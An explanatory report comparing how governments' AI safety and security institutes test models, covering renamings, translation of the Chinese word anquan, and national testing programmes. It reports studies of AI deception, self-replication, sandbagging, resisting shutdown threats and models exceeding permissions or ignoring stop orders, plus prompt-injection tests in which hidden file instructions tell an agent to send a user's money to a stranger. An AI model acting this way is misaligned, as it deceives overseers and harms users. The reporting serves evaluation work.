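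The struggle over Anthropic's models in June 2026 is a more likely reason. The Commerce Department used export controls to block Mythos and Fable, a decision Transformer attributes to a contest among people the president listened to. The centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities, but the evaluations apparently had little influence. The administration has since given the centre a role in its framework for testing frontier models, which stems from the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). The White House would want the testers closer for that work whatever the centre was called.

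### The order on "Super Intelligence"

The second renaming had little to do with testing. Trump tried out the term in a speech at the United Nations and then asked his followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. Stanciuc reports that "super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The order Trump signed about a week after the speech mentions no other consultation.

Executive Order 14434, of 29 September 2026, tells agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Where the rule applies, it also forbids them to "acknowledge the usage" of the old terms, as quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). The order does not change existing statutes, regulations, contracts or grants. In *AI by any other name?*, the lawyer Dickey therefore sees the immediate change as one of language.

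The order borrows its definition from the existing law on AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people, including spam filters. But as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the technology industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond any human's. A foreign official who reads that the centre tests "SI systems" could easily misunderstand what is being tested.

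A line-by-line comparison shows almost no change in the centre's duties between June 2025 and autumn 2026. The new text replaces "AI" with "SI" and CAISI with CAISSI. The only other difference is that the centre now works with "NIST staff", where the older text named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. That edit probably predates the order, because a copy of the page from April 2026, kept by Longterm Wiki, already has "NIST staff" in the last of the six duties. The new text still refers to the "Department of Defense", although Trump has ordered a new name for that department as well, so the update looks like a find-and-replace rather than a rethinking of the mandate.

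Under its new name, the centre has continued to work on familiar subjects that it could have pursued under the old one. According to NIST's list, it is asking for comments until February 2027 on a draft about evaluating "SI-driven uplift". Uplift is how much more someone can do with a model than without it, and the British institute was measuring it when it had novices write instructions for recovering a virus. The centre has also written guidance on preparing for incidents during the training and evaluation of models.

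This is good evidence that a label can change without changing the tests. But the order replaced the word "AI", and "safety" had already gone fifteen months earlier, so it can't show what losing that word does. Two months is also a short time for a new word to affect budgets and job descriptions.

Agencies have so far treated "AI" and "Super Intelligence" as synonyms. Inside the Suits counted 45 uses of "AI" and none of "Super Intelligence" on the White House's AI site on 2 October. By the end of the month, this had completely reversed. Elsewhere the change was slower. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026) mentions a Pentagon project that went out under the old term a day after the order. The National Institutes of Health put up banners to warn visitors that they might see both terms. On 6 December Giella found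 that officials were mostly complying but that the old term was still in use. A State Department page calls its programme on AI supply chains an effort on "Super Intelligence", then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects listed have "AI" in their names. None of this is necessarily defiance, since the order sets no deadline for the switch and lets older documents keep their wording.

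The word could still change the tests through legislation. The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to send the president a draft bill with a legal definition of "Super Intelligence". No proposal seems to have become public by early December, and Giella still gave the borrowed definition eight days after the deadline. Kratsios may well have met the deadline, because the order does not require him to publish the draft.

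The content of that text matters because five of the centre's six duties now use the term "SI". In its alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, the law firm Wiley Rein expects that a new definition could extend to the laws that authorise NIST's work on AI standards. If Congress reserved the term for the most capable models, a mandate that depends on it could exclude the many weaker models that can still help an attacker. Congress may refuse to use the term at all. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, promised that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model at or near superintelligence.

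## What do Chinese evaluators test under one word for safety and security?

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so Chinese officials have never had to choose between them. In AI it also covers keeping a model from writing things the Communist Party objects to, which neither English word suggests. Companies must test for this before offering a chatbot to the public. Chinese researchers also test whether models can hack, help with biological weapons or escape human control, much as the British institute does, but no rule seems to require those tests.

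### What a translation leaves out

Translators of Chinese documents on AI have to decide whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security". In May 2024, two government agencies issued a draft national standard for generative AI services, such as chatbots and image generators, and gave it the English title "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The translators explain in a footnote that they chose "safety" because the draft is mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, and less about deliberate abuse or sabotage.

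That is a reasonable choice by the usual English definitions. A reader would expect "safety" in the title to mean tests for malfunctions, or "security" to mean tests for hacking, but the first risk on the draft's list is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. CSET's introduction is clearer than either title, explaining that the draft is mostly meant to keep AI systems from producing content the Party finds objectionable.

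The same problem affects a December 2024 pledge in which 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, promised a system for testing their models. The Chinese title has only *anquan*, while the English version speaks of "AI safety and security", according to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language. The Chinese title doesn't show whether the companies had accidents, attackers or forbidden content in mind. Someone who read only the English would think they had promised two separate things, and would probably take "safety" to include keeping AI under human control.

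Even the name of China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes changes in translation. In English it is the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, but the Chinese name puts development first and means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) also gives the Chinese name. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, often renders the single Chinese word for both safety and security as "safety/security", which is clumsy but is the only one of these translations that doesn't mislead the reader.

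### Who tests

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has the most power over testing. Before launching a model in China, a company must by law file it with the regulator and meet the regulator's standards. The company does much of the testing itself, and the draft standard is written for companies that assess their own models. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* cites an analysis of 3,739 generative AI tools in the official registry. That is far more than the British institute's Trends Report covered, though many of the Chinese tools may run on the same few models.

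The regulator relies on TC260, a committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards but doesn't test models. TC260 wrote the draft that CSET translated, and the final standard took effect in November 2025. The committee also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary document that lists risks and suggests how to address them.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has evaluated AI systems for outside companies since 2018. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey from October 2024, suggests that companies take part largely because they can show customers a good score.

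The ministry is now building another benchmark through a different research centre. In *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, published in the South China Morning Post on 13 July, Chen (2026) reported that work had started and that the centre was recruiting companies and experts because it considered existing frameworks inadequate.

Tests for the most severe risks come mainly from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institution that also develops AI. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has also published a benchmark. Both are research bodies, and neither decides whether a company may release a model.

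CnAISDA doesn't appear to test anything, though it is the body that foreign governments are most likely to mistake for China's tester. Singer and colleagues found in June 2025 that it mainly represented China abroad and did not seem designed to evaluate models. Several of its members, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, were already running tests under their own names. There has been no public sign since then that CnAISDA has begun testing. The Chinese tests of severe risks published in 2026 come from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the institute in Beijing.

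CnAISDA's role abroad may be shrinking too. In 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new international organisation would replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety diplomacy. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found that organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) says it is meant to promote "beneficial, safe and fair" AI, a much vaguer task than testing models. A foreign institute that wants to compare results would do better to approach CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory, as *Chinese AISI Counterparts* recommended before CnAISDA existed.

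### What companies have to test for

The draft standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, such as by ethnicity, sex, age or health. Five are commercial, such as disclosing other people's trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in services such as medical advice, where mistakes matter more.

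Political content comes first, but most of the list would look familiar to a regulator elsewhere. Chinese companies have to test for nine forms of discrimination, while British ministers told their institute not to focus on bias. The names give a reader no reason to expect China to be the government that tests for discrimination.

A company writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updates it every month and checks the model's answers against numerical limits. The draft requires at least 50 questions on each political risk and each kind of discrimination, and at least 20 on each other risk. It also requires questions that the model should not refuse, about subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs". A company therefore can't pass by training its chatbot to refuse all political questions, and the chatbot's answers presumably have to be acceptable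 too.

An organisation that helped draft the standard also helped write a set of sample questions that show what "acceptably" might mean. The sellers marketed the set as a supplement to the standard. According to the China Media Project, the set treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible "terrorism and extremism". The questions are not part of the standard, so companies might not use them, but they are the best public evidence of how people close to the drafting understood it.

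None of the 31 risks in the draft is about cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an early version of the technical document behind the standard mentioned "long-term risks", including deception by AI and the production of biological weapons, but the first draft of the national standard left them out.

The industry ministry's new benchmark seems to follow the same list, since it will also cover 31 risks in five categories. Its six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The testers plan to combine automated stress tests with human review, and to try jailbreaks. The six dimensions do not include offensive cyber ability, although AI hacking was already in the news after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April over its ability to find and exploit software flaws. "Value alignment"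 could include loss of control, but in Chinese benchmarks it could just as well mean agreement with official values.

### What CAICT tests

CAICT's work is broader than the list for public services, but harder to follow. It published the first results of its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. These covered violence, gender bias, "public order and morality", "anti-human inclinations" and whether a model made demands on its own behalf. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* translates the last item as "appeals for rights", while ChinAI has "appeal for power". Asking for power is much more worrying than asking for rights, so here too an English reader's impression of the test depends on the translator.

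In late 2024 CAICT tested seven language models and nine models that also handle images against various attacks, including prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Its update for early 2025 covered only hallucination, or making things up. CAICT found that all 15 models tested had a hallucination rate above 10%, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

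Ding concluded at first that CAICT had narrowed its benchmark, and later corrected himself. He had missed a set of tests on models that write computer code. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* gives the results, published in July 2025, for nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek:

| CAICT's rating | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
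| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

Much of CAICT's other work concerns content. With Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, it examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes out before it answers, and found "sensitive categories" in 6% of cases. CAICT called this a new kind of content risk. It also reported that attackers could triple the rate of harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025. CAICT doesn't name the model in most of its published results, so outsiders can't repeat the test or learn which product did badly. The British Trends Report has the same weakness.

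For 2026 CAICT invited companies to register their models, planned the tests for June and July, and promised certificates and published results afterwards. The programme has five categories:

- the models themselves, including those that write code
- the platforms on which companies build models
- applications, such as AI on smartphones
- AI that does *anquan* work, including automated tests by agents
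- infrastructure, including how much code AI writes on its own

The fourth category would seem strange under the English word "safety". It measures how useful AI is for protecting things, while most of the others measure whether AI is safe or secure. *Anquan* covers both kinds of test, so CAICT can put them in one programme without explanation. A foreign government shown a CAICT "safety" certificate would need to ask which category it came from.

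According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT ranked loss of control as "medium-low priority" in one report because the harm would be very severe but is unlikely in the near term. CAICT recommended long-term monitoring.

### Risks on paper and risks in the laboratory

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) covers much more alarming risks than the list for public services does. They include threats to "ideological security", AI-assisted cyberattacks, and AI helping non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The framework warns that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to seize control from humans. It also lists foreign export restrictions on chips as a risk.

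Version 2.0 of the framework, published in September 2025, divided the risks into finer categories and added measures such as kill switches. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) read it as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote that the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. In English-speaking countries, different government offices would usually handle those three aims.

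TC260 replaced that version on 14 September 2026, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), an announcement carried by the state news agency Xinhua (新华网). The World Internet Conference notes that version 3.0 has a separate part on agents. Under the new version, companies should also assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should make spot checks.

That is still partly a plan. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report carried by China National Radio (央广网), an official at the cyberspace regulator's technical centre admits that regular professional testing is missing in several areas. He names contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of safeguards. These fairly ordinary problems are far easier to test for than an AI that seizes power. If regular tests for them don't exist yet, the framework's inclusion of more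 exotic risks isn't evidence that anyone in government is measuring those risks.

The comparison below uses the 2024 draft for the middle column. TC260's framework has included every risk in the table since its first version.

| Risk | Among the 31 risks for public services | Tested by, apart from the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | Yes | CAICT |
| Discrimination | Yes | CAICT |
| Privacy | Yes | Planned by the industry ministry |
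| False statements | Yes | CAICT |
| Jailbreaks and similar attacks | No, but companies must monitor for attacks | CAICT |
| Cyberattacks | No | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Biological and chemical weapons | No | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Loss of control | No | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing institute |

The same committee wrote the framework and the draft standard, and both titles include *anquan*, so the word can't explain why only one of the documents covers biological weapons. The more likely reason is that companies must meet the standard but may ignore the framework.

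### The frontier tests

Shanghai AI Lab has tested for some risks outside the compulsory list. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, AI research without human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between agents. The laboratory sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached red in any area, and none reached yellow for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models reached yellow for self-replication and for deception.

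A February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 models, eight Chinese and five American, and named them all. It updated five of the seven areas and included no new work on biology, chemistry or collusion.

The Shanghai team used two kinds of test for cyber offence. In the first, a model had to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. Models solved easy and medium puzzles but failed those that needed long planning, and they seldom recovered from a mistake. The second used 32 simulated environments to test whether a model could carry out an attack on its own. The team stopped testing in January 2026, and models have improved since. The World Internet Conference reported in November that recent models are better at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the limits the team found are probably out of date.

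The Shanghai team's work on loss of control resembles the British institute's quite closely. Both look for sandbagging and test whether a model can copy itself to another machine. The Shanghai team added a scenario in which the model faces repeated threats of shutdown. They also found that between 1% and 5% bad training data was enough to make a model dishonest about unrelated subjects.

Both countries test persuasion, but they use different methods. The British study used human participants, while the Shanghai update had models try to persuade other models. Testing on models is much cheaper, and it may matter as AI agents begin to deal with one another, but it provides little evidence of how easily a chatbot could change a voter's mind. The Shanghai team then trained models to resist manipulation, which reduced the shift in the models' opinions by up to 62%.

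In Beijing, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for frontier risks. The World Internet Conference reported that some models tested with it in simulated operating systems and databases exceeded their permissions or ignored a human's instruction to stop. Staff of the Beijing institute helped write the conference's report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

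Activity has increased in 2026, although much of it has produced more frameworks. 王 and 高 (2026) reported for state television, in *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布*, that speakers at a forum in Shanghai on 19 July released five pieces of work on monitoring frontier risks, grading them and responding to agents that escape control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping's speech at that month's World AI Conference, in which he called for measures "to forestall loss of control". His speech makes it easier for Chinese scientists to get support for such tests, but the tests are not yet compulsory.

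### Do China and the West mean the same thing?

Western observers disagree about what this means. Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues more cautiously that Chinese policy documents have begun to include international concerns under *anquan*. His colleague Scott Singer saw a "surprising consensus" in the companies' December 2024 pledge.

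Alex Colville of the China Media Project thinks they are reading too much into a shared vocabulary. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge also contributed to the national standard, which includes rules on core socialist values. He thinks these companies probably understood "safety and security" in the pledge the way the standard does, with the Party's political security first. The signatories also promised red-teaming, which in the West usually means a determined attempt to make a model misbehave. Colville points out that in the standard it means asking the model questions from the question bank.

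He also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, for cultural exchange programmes that help preserve Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek offered no programmes and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's model recommended some programmes, along with official initiatives. These answers fit what the standard requires, but he put only one question to three models, and the answers could reflect the training data as much as the regulator's tests.

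Colville is right about the compulsory tests. A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China has to show that the chatbot handles political content correctly, but the draft standard doesn't require a test of whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Clark's sentence is too sweeping, because "China" includes both the scientists who test for self-replication and the regulators who don't require that test.

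Sheehan's position fits the evidence better. The Shanghai tests show that at least one government-backed laboratory measures much the same severe risks as the British institute, and on American models as well as Chinese ones. Sheehan also acknowledges the politics. He and Singer describe the Party's focus on "information content" as "unwavering". The China Media Project (2024), which takes the other side, also pointed out that the first framework covered AI seizing control from humans.

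Colville goes too far when he treats the political meaning as the one the companies must have had in mind, because a company can intend both meanings. Zhipu's chatbot told him that there was "no such thing as a 'democratization process' in Taiwan". In November 2026 the same company, now called Z.AI, published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a Chinese group concerned with catastrophic risks. The framework lists three Z.AI staff as contributors (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026).

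Chinese companies largely decide for themselves what to do about severe risks. In an interview that ChinAI summarises, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan explains that Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming and relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and prompt reports to the government. Outsiders can seldom check how well that works. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. Only nine of those 31 had results available by launch. The companies may have tested many of the other models in private, and those behind public chatbots in China must have run the content tests. For most of these models, however, it is impossible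 to tell whether the companies also tested for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

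## Do institutes that kept the word "safety" test different things?

Japan, South Korea and Singapore each still have an AI Safety Institute. Comparing them with Britain and the United States, which dropped "safety", can help show whether governments that drop the word also drop tests. The Japanese institute still asks companies to check for unfairness, which British ministers told their institute not to address. Otherwise, the institutes in Japan and South Korea want to test for many of the same risks as the British one, though all three have published far less than it has.

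### Japan

The Japan AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 and had about 30 staff in March 2026, some of them part-time. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines "safety" broadly to include fairness, privacy, transparency and protection from outside attacks, so security is officially part of safety in Japan.

Most of the Japan AI Safety Institute's work is guidance for companies. The institute's slides list ten headings in its guide to evaluation, including toxic output, disinformation and manipulation, fairness, privacy and high-risk uses. In July 2026 the institute revised the guide to cover AI agents.

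The institute has also published a free tool that companies can use to check their own systems. *AISIの活動紹介* (村上, 2026), a set of slides by the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, says the tool reuses existing software such as Inspect for its automated tests. The British institute developed Inspect, so a Japanese company doing a "safety" check may be running a "security" institute's program. Other checks don't test the model. One is whether the developer has written a system card, a document that describes the system and its risks.

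In April 2026 Japan's institute could neither build its own evaluation tools nor evaluate models itself, according to 内閣府's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a Cabinet Office proposal for strengthening it. The institute relied on national laboratories and had recently begun to hire companies. For instance, the National Institute of Informatics prepared data for making language models' Japanese answers safer, and the electronics company NEC built a tool that automatically checks whether a model gives out harmful information. The institute then released the results under its own name. It did not check models for backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer people's beliefs. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of staff and money.

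The government wants to fix this without changing the name. In December 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told ministers to expand the AI Safety Institute to 200 people, as in Britain, and to do everything possible for AI *security*. An extra budget provided 8.8 billion yen, up from 380 million yen in the previous year's. The Cabinet Office plans to build a testing environment in the 2026 financial year and, by 2028, to run evaluations covering chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright infringement.

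Cyberattacks have since become more prominent. In June 2026 the government drafted a revision of its national AI plan, six months after adopting the original. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that the draft highlights attacks using AI, with Anthropic's Mythos in mind. NICT, one of the institute's partner laboratories, is also working with two companies on a platform to continually test chatbots with awkward questions. The three hope to have it running in the next financial year, according to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026).

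Japan's official documents can make its testing look more advanced than it is. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the rules of governments that have no leading AI developer at home. It groups Japan with Britain and Canada as states that carry out evaluations themselves. But the Cabinet Office, which is better placed to know, had said four months earlier that the Japanese institute couldn't carry out evaluations itself.

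Schwab and colleagues are more persuasive on Japan's purchasing rules. Companies that sell generative AI to the government must complete check sheets and have their systems verified before release and again after a major update. This is formally only guidance, but a Japanese expert told the survey team that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

### South Korea and Singapore

Korea's institute would be harder to rename than the American centre. Its name is in the country's AI Basic Act, so a minister probably can't change it by announcement, the way Lutnick did. Article 12 is titled "AI Safety Institute" in the text from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), and the law took effect in January 2026, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* describes the institute's role under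 the law as researching and analysing safety risks.

The Korea AI Safety Institute is responsible for risks that need "national-level management". Its *AI Safety Assessment* gives two examples. One is a model that could help someone make or obtain chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model that escapes human oversight by getting around safety mechanisms, deceiving people or copying itself without consent. The British institute, which uses the word "security", tests for much the same things.

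Korea published its first safety evaluation in December 2025. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the Korean company Kakao, scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3 on various safety benchmarks. Both foreign models were released in 2024 and anyone could download them, so the testers needed little help from foreign developers. The comparison gives little indication of how Kakao's model would do against the best models of the time. It also allowed the science ministry, which supports the Korean AI industry, to announce that a Korean model had done better than foreign ones.

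The Korean and Japanese institutes, which both still had "safety" in their names, held their first joint technical workshop in October 2026, with 30 participants. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* that the Korean side presented its red-teaming of models that handle images or sound as well as text.

Singapore has mainly contributed published methods. Its institute is the Digital Trust Centre, an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University that the government gave the role in May 2024. Schwab and colleagues list several Singaporean guides and toolkits on red-teaming, hidden instructions that hijack a model, and tampering with training data. One, AI Verify, lists specific technical attacks and also covers chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Companies don't have to use any of these. The government promised in 2023 to test frontier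 models itself, which Schwab and colleagues call its only firm commitment in this area.

Singapore also coordinates tests by others. It runs an international red-teaming challenge, which the Japanese institute and private Japanese security companies joined in January 2026.

### Canada

It isn't clear whether Canada's institute has kept "safety" in its name. Schwab and colleagues write in their survey that it is now called the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute. But the Canadian government still called it the Canadian AI Safety Institute in October 2026, two months after the survey came out. The new name is also almost identical to the one the international network adopted in December 2025. The government may have been slow to use the new name, or the survey team may have confused the institute with the network.

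Canada's work so far seems to be mostly research. A Canadian expert told the survey team that one body runs academic research programmes while another does research directed by the government. The national research council had recently advertised for people to evaluate frontier models, which suggests this testing is at an early stage. Canada also has a voluntary code for AI companies, but the expert said it has little influence because major frontier developers haven't signed it.

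However, the Canadian institute joined the British one in launching the Alignment Project, a large alignment fund, in 2025, so the two support the same research despite their different names.

### The European Union

The EU uses both words. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, has a chapter called "Safety and Security", which applies to the most capable models. The chapter names four systemic risks that developers must always assess:

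- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The developers do most of the testing. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Code explains how a developer can meet this and other duties, but it binds only the companies that sign it. The Code and a document from the British institute are the only two in the survey that mention testing for human uplift.

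The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers and can fine them. In a 2025 call for tenders, the Commission offered contractors about €9 million for work that included modelling and evaluating the four risks. It has since promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity, including for cybersecurity, by 2027, so the Office probably can't yet do all the testing it would like. Schwab and colleagues' survey covers legal powers, not how officials use them, so it doesn't show whether the Office has tested a model itself.

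### What twenty jurisdictions require

The survey covers nineteen countries and the EU up to 30 July 2026, but not the United States or China. In sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it. Each provision is roughly one section of a law, guideline, strategy or draft bill.

Only six of these provisions legally require anyone to test a model, and only two of those, the EU's rule on adversarial testing and Article 30 of Korea's AI law, apply to the company that built the model. The survey's abstract gives the EU as the only case, but the detailed findings include Korea. Another 23 provisions set up institutes, toolkits or testing programmes without requiring a test.

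When the documents ask for a test, the organisation responsible for the AI usually runs it. Ninety of the 136 provisions provide for self-assessment, 30 allow testing by an independent third party, and some allow both. Schwab and colleagues also found that most documents that ask for safety testing don't define failure.

Eleven of the jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. Britain's "security" institute and the "safety" institutes in Japan, Korea and Singapore all lack enforcement powers.

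The World Internet Conference reached a similar conclusion using a different method. Its researchers assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance.

The Australian state of New South Wales, which has no role in the international network, asks some of the most direct questions about loss of control. Its agencies must use an assessment framework that covers whether an AI system can be shut down without resisting, as well as deception, collusion and self-preservation.

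The survey acknowledges that basing its definitions partly on EU law biases it towards the EU. It also excludes defence and national security. This exclusion matters for Britain, whose institute does defence work, and for any country that tests models in secret.

### The risks side by side

In the table, "tested" means a government or government-backed body has published results, alone or with a partner. "Named" means an official document lists the risk or describes planned work on it. "Absent" means the body's published remit or list of tests leaves the risk out. "Unclear" means the documents described so far don't settle the matter. Joint exercises between countries don't count. "Cyber" means help with hacking, and "foreign influence" means the danger that a model serves another government's aims.

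| State and main word | Cyber | Chemical, biological | Loss of control | Manipulation | Political content | Bias | Foreign influence | Fraud, crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, "security" | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Absent | Absent | Unclear | Named |
| United States, "standards" | Tested | Tested | Named, for foreign models | Absent | Absent | Absent | Tested | Absent |
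| China, *anquan* | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Unclear | Named |
| EU, "safety and security" | Named | Named | Named | Named | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Japan, "safety" | Named | Named | Unclear | Named | Absent | Named | Absent | Named |
| South Korea, "safety" | Unclear | Named | Named | Named | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Singapore, "safety" | Unclear | Named | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
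| Canada, "safety" or "measurement" | Unclear | Unclear | Named | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Korea's row has no "tested" cell because MLex's summary of the Kakao evaluation doesn't give the risks behind the scores.

### What explains the differences

An institute's name is a poor guide to what its state tests. The published results on loss of control come from Britain and China, although loss of control can happen without an attacker and so ought to be the speciality of "safety" institutes. Bias fits the "safety" name better, since Japan's guide includes it and the British and American lists do not. But Chinese testers also check for bias, under the term *anquan*.

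Technical capacity better explains the first four columns. The Japan AI Safety Institute estimates its own staff at about 30, the British institute's at about 200, and the American centre's and the EU AI Office's at about 60 each. Access to models helps too. Five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, let the American centre test models before launch, according to mt.co.kr (2026). Japan has a more modest agreement with Anthropic to share information, develop evaluation tools and discuss trends, according to the Cabinet Office. Shanghai AI Laboratory develops AI itself, so it already has much of the expertise it needs.

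Whether a government can legally require tests is a better guide to who does the testing than to what they test for. The EU and Korea can compel developers to evaluate their models, but neither appears to have published many tests of its own. The British institute has no such power but has published results on all four of the severe risks. The law clearly affects what is tested only in China, where companies must test for political content and discrimination before launching a chatbot.

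Domestic politics explains most of the remaining columns. China's government is the only one in the table that tests for political content as such. The American centre has an explicit duty to look for foreign influence, and in 2025 it measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government narratives. The two governments may even be testing the same answers. A Chinese tester would pass a chatbot's answer that Taiwan is part of China, while an American tester might count it as evidence of foreign influence.

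Eight rows are too few to separate these explanations, especially when so many cells are unclear. The states also copy one another, so they aren't eight independent cases. Unpublished tests could change the table a great deal. The British row would have been much emptier in the summer of 2025, before the institute published most of its results, and Korea, Singapore or Canada could be in that position now.

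Japan is the most useful comparison because its institute kept "safety" in its name while the government's plans for it changed. The Cabinet Office interpreted the British renaming as a shift from safety to security, then proposed that Japan's own institute should test for misuse and work more on cyberattacks. If Japan carries out that plan, its institute will have moved in the same direction as Britain's. The plan shows that a government can decide to do more security work without first removing "safety" from its institute's name. It doesn't prove that the name made no difference in Britain, since Japan was deliberately following the British example.

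## Do institutes get the same result when they test the same model?

Two institutes can test the same model for the same risk and still report different findings. The international network has run joint exercises to learn how that happens, and Britain and the United States have both published tests of several Chinese models. Their results on hacking are close, but results differ more when testers choose different tasks or compare a model with different competing models. Some of those choices depend on what a government wants to find out.

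### Joint exercises

The network has published exercises from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. In the February exercise, members tested models through conversations in several languages and used one AI model to score the answers.

The July exercise was harder because it tested AI agents. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe two groups, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other led by Britain on cyberattacks. Japan AISI's *共同テスト演習の評価レポートが公表されました*, which announces the reports on the February and July exercises, mentions ten participating countries. But Seah and colleagues list nine members for July, and the United States is not one of them.

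The fraud group gave agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. The report calls the agents Model A, a larger closed model, and Model B, a smaller open-weight model (anyone can download its weights). Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average, with rates from 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B averaged 23%, with rates from 14% to 35%.

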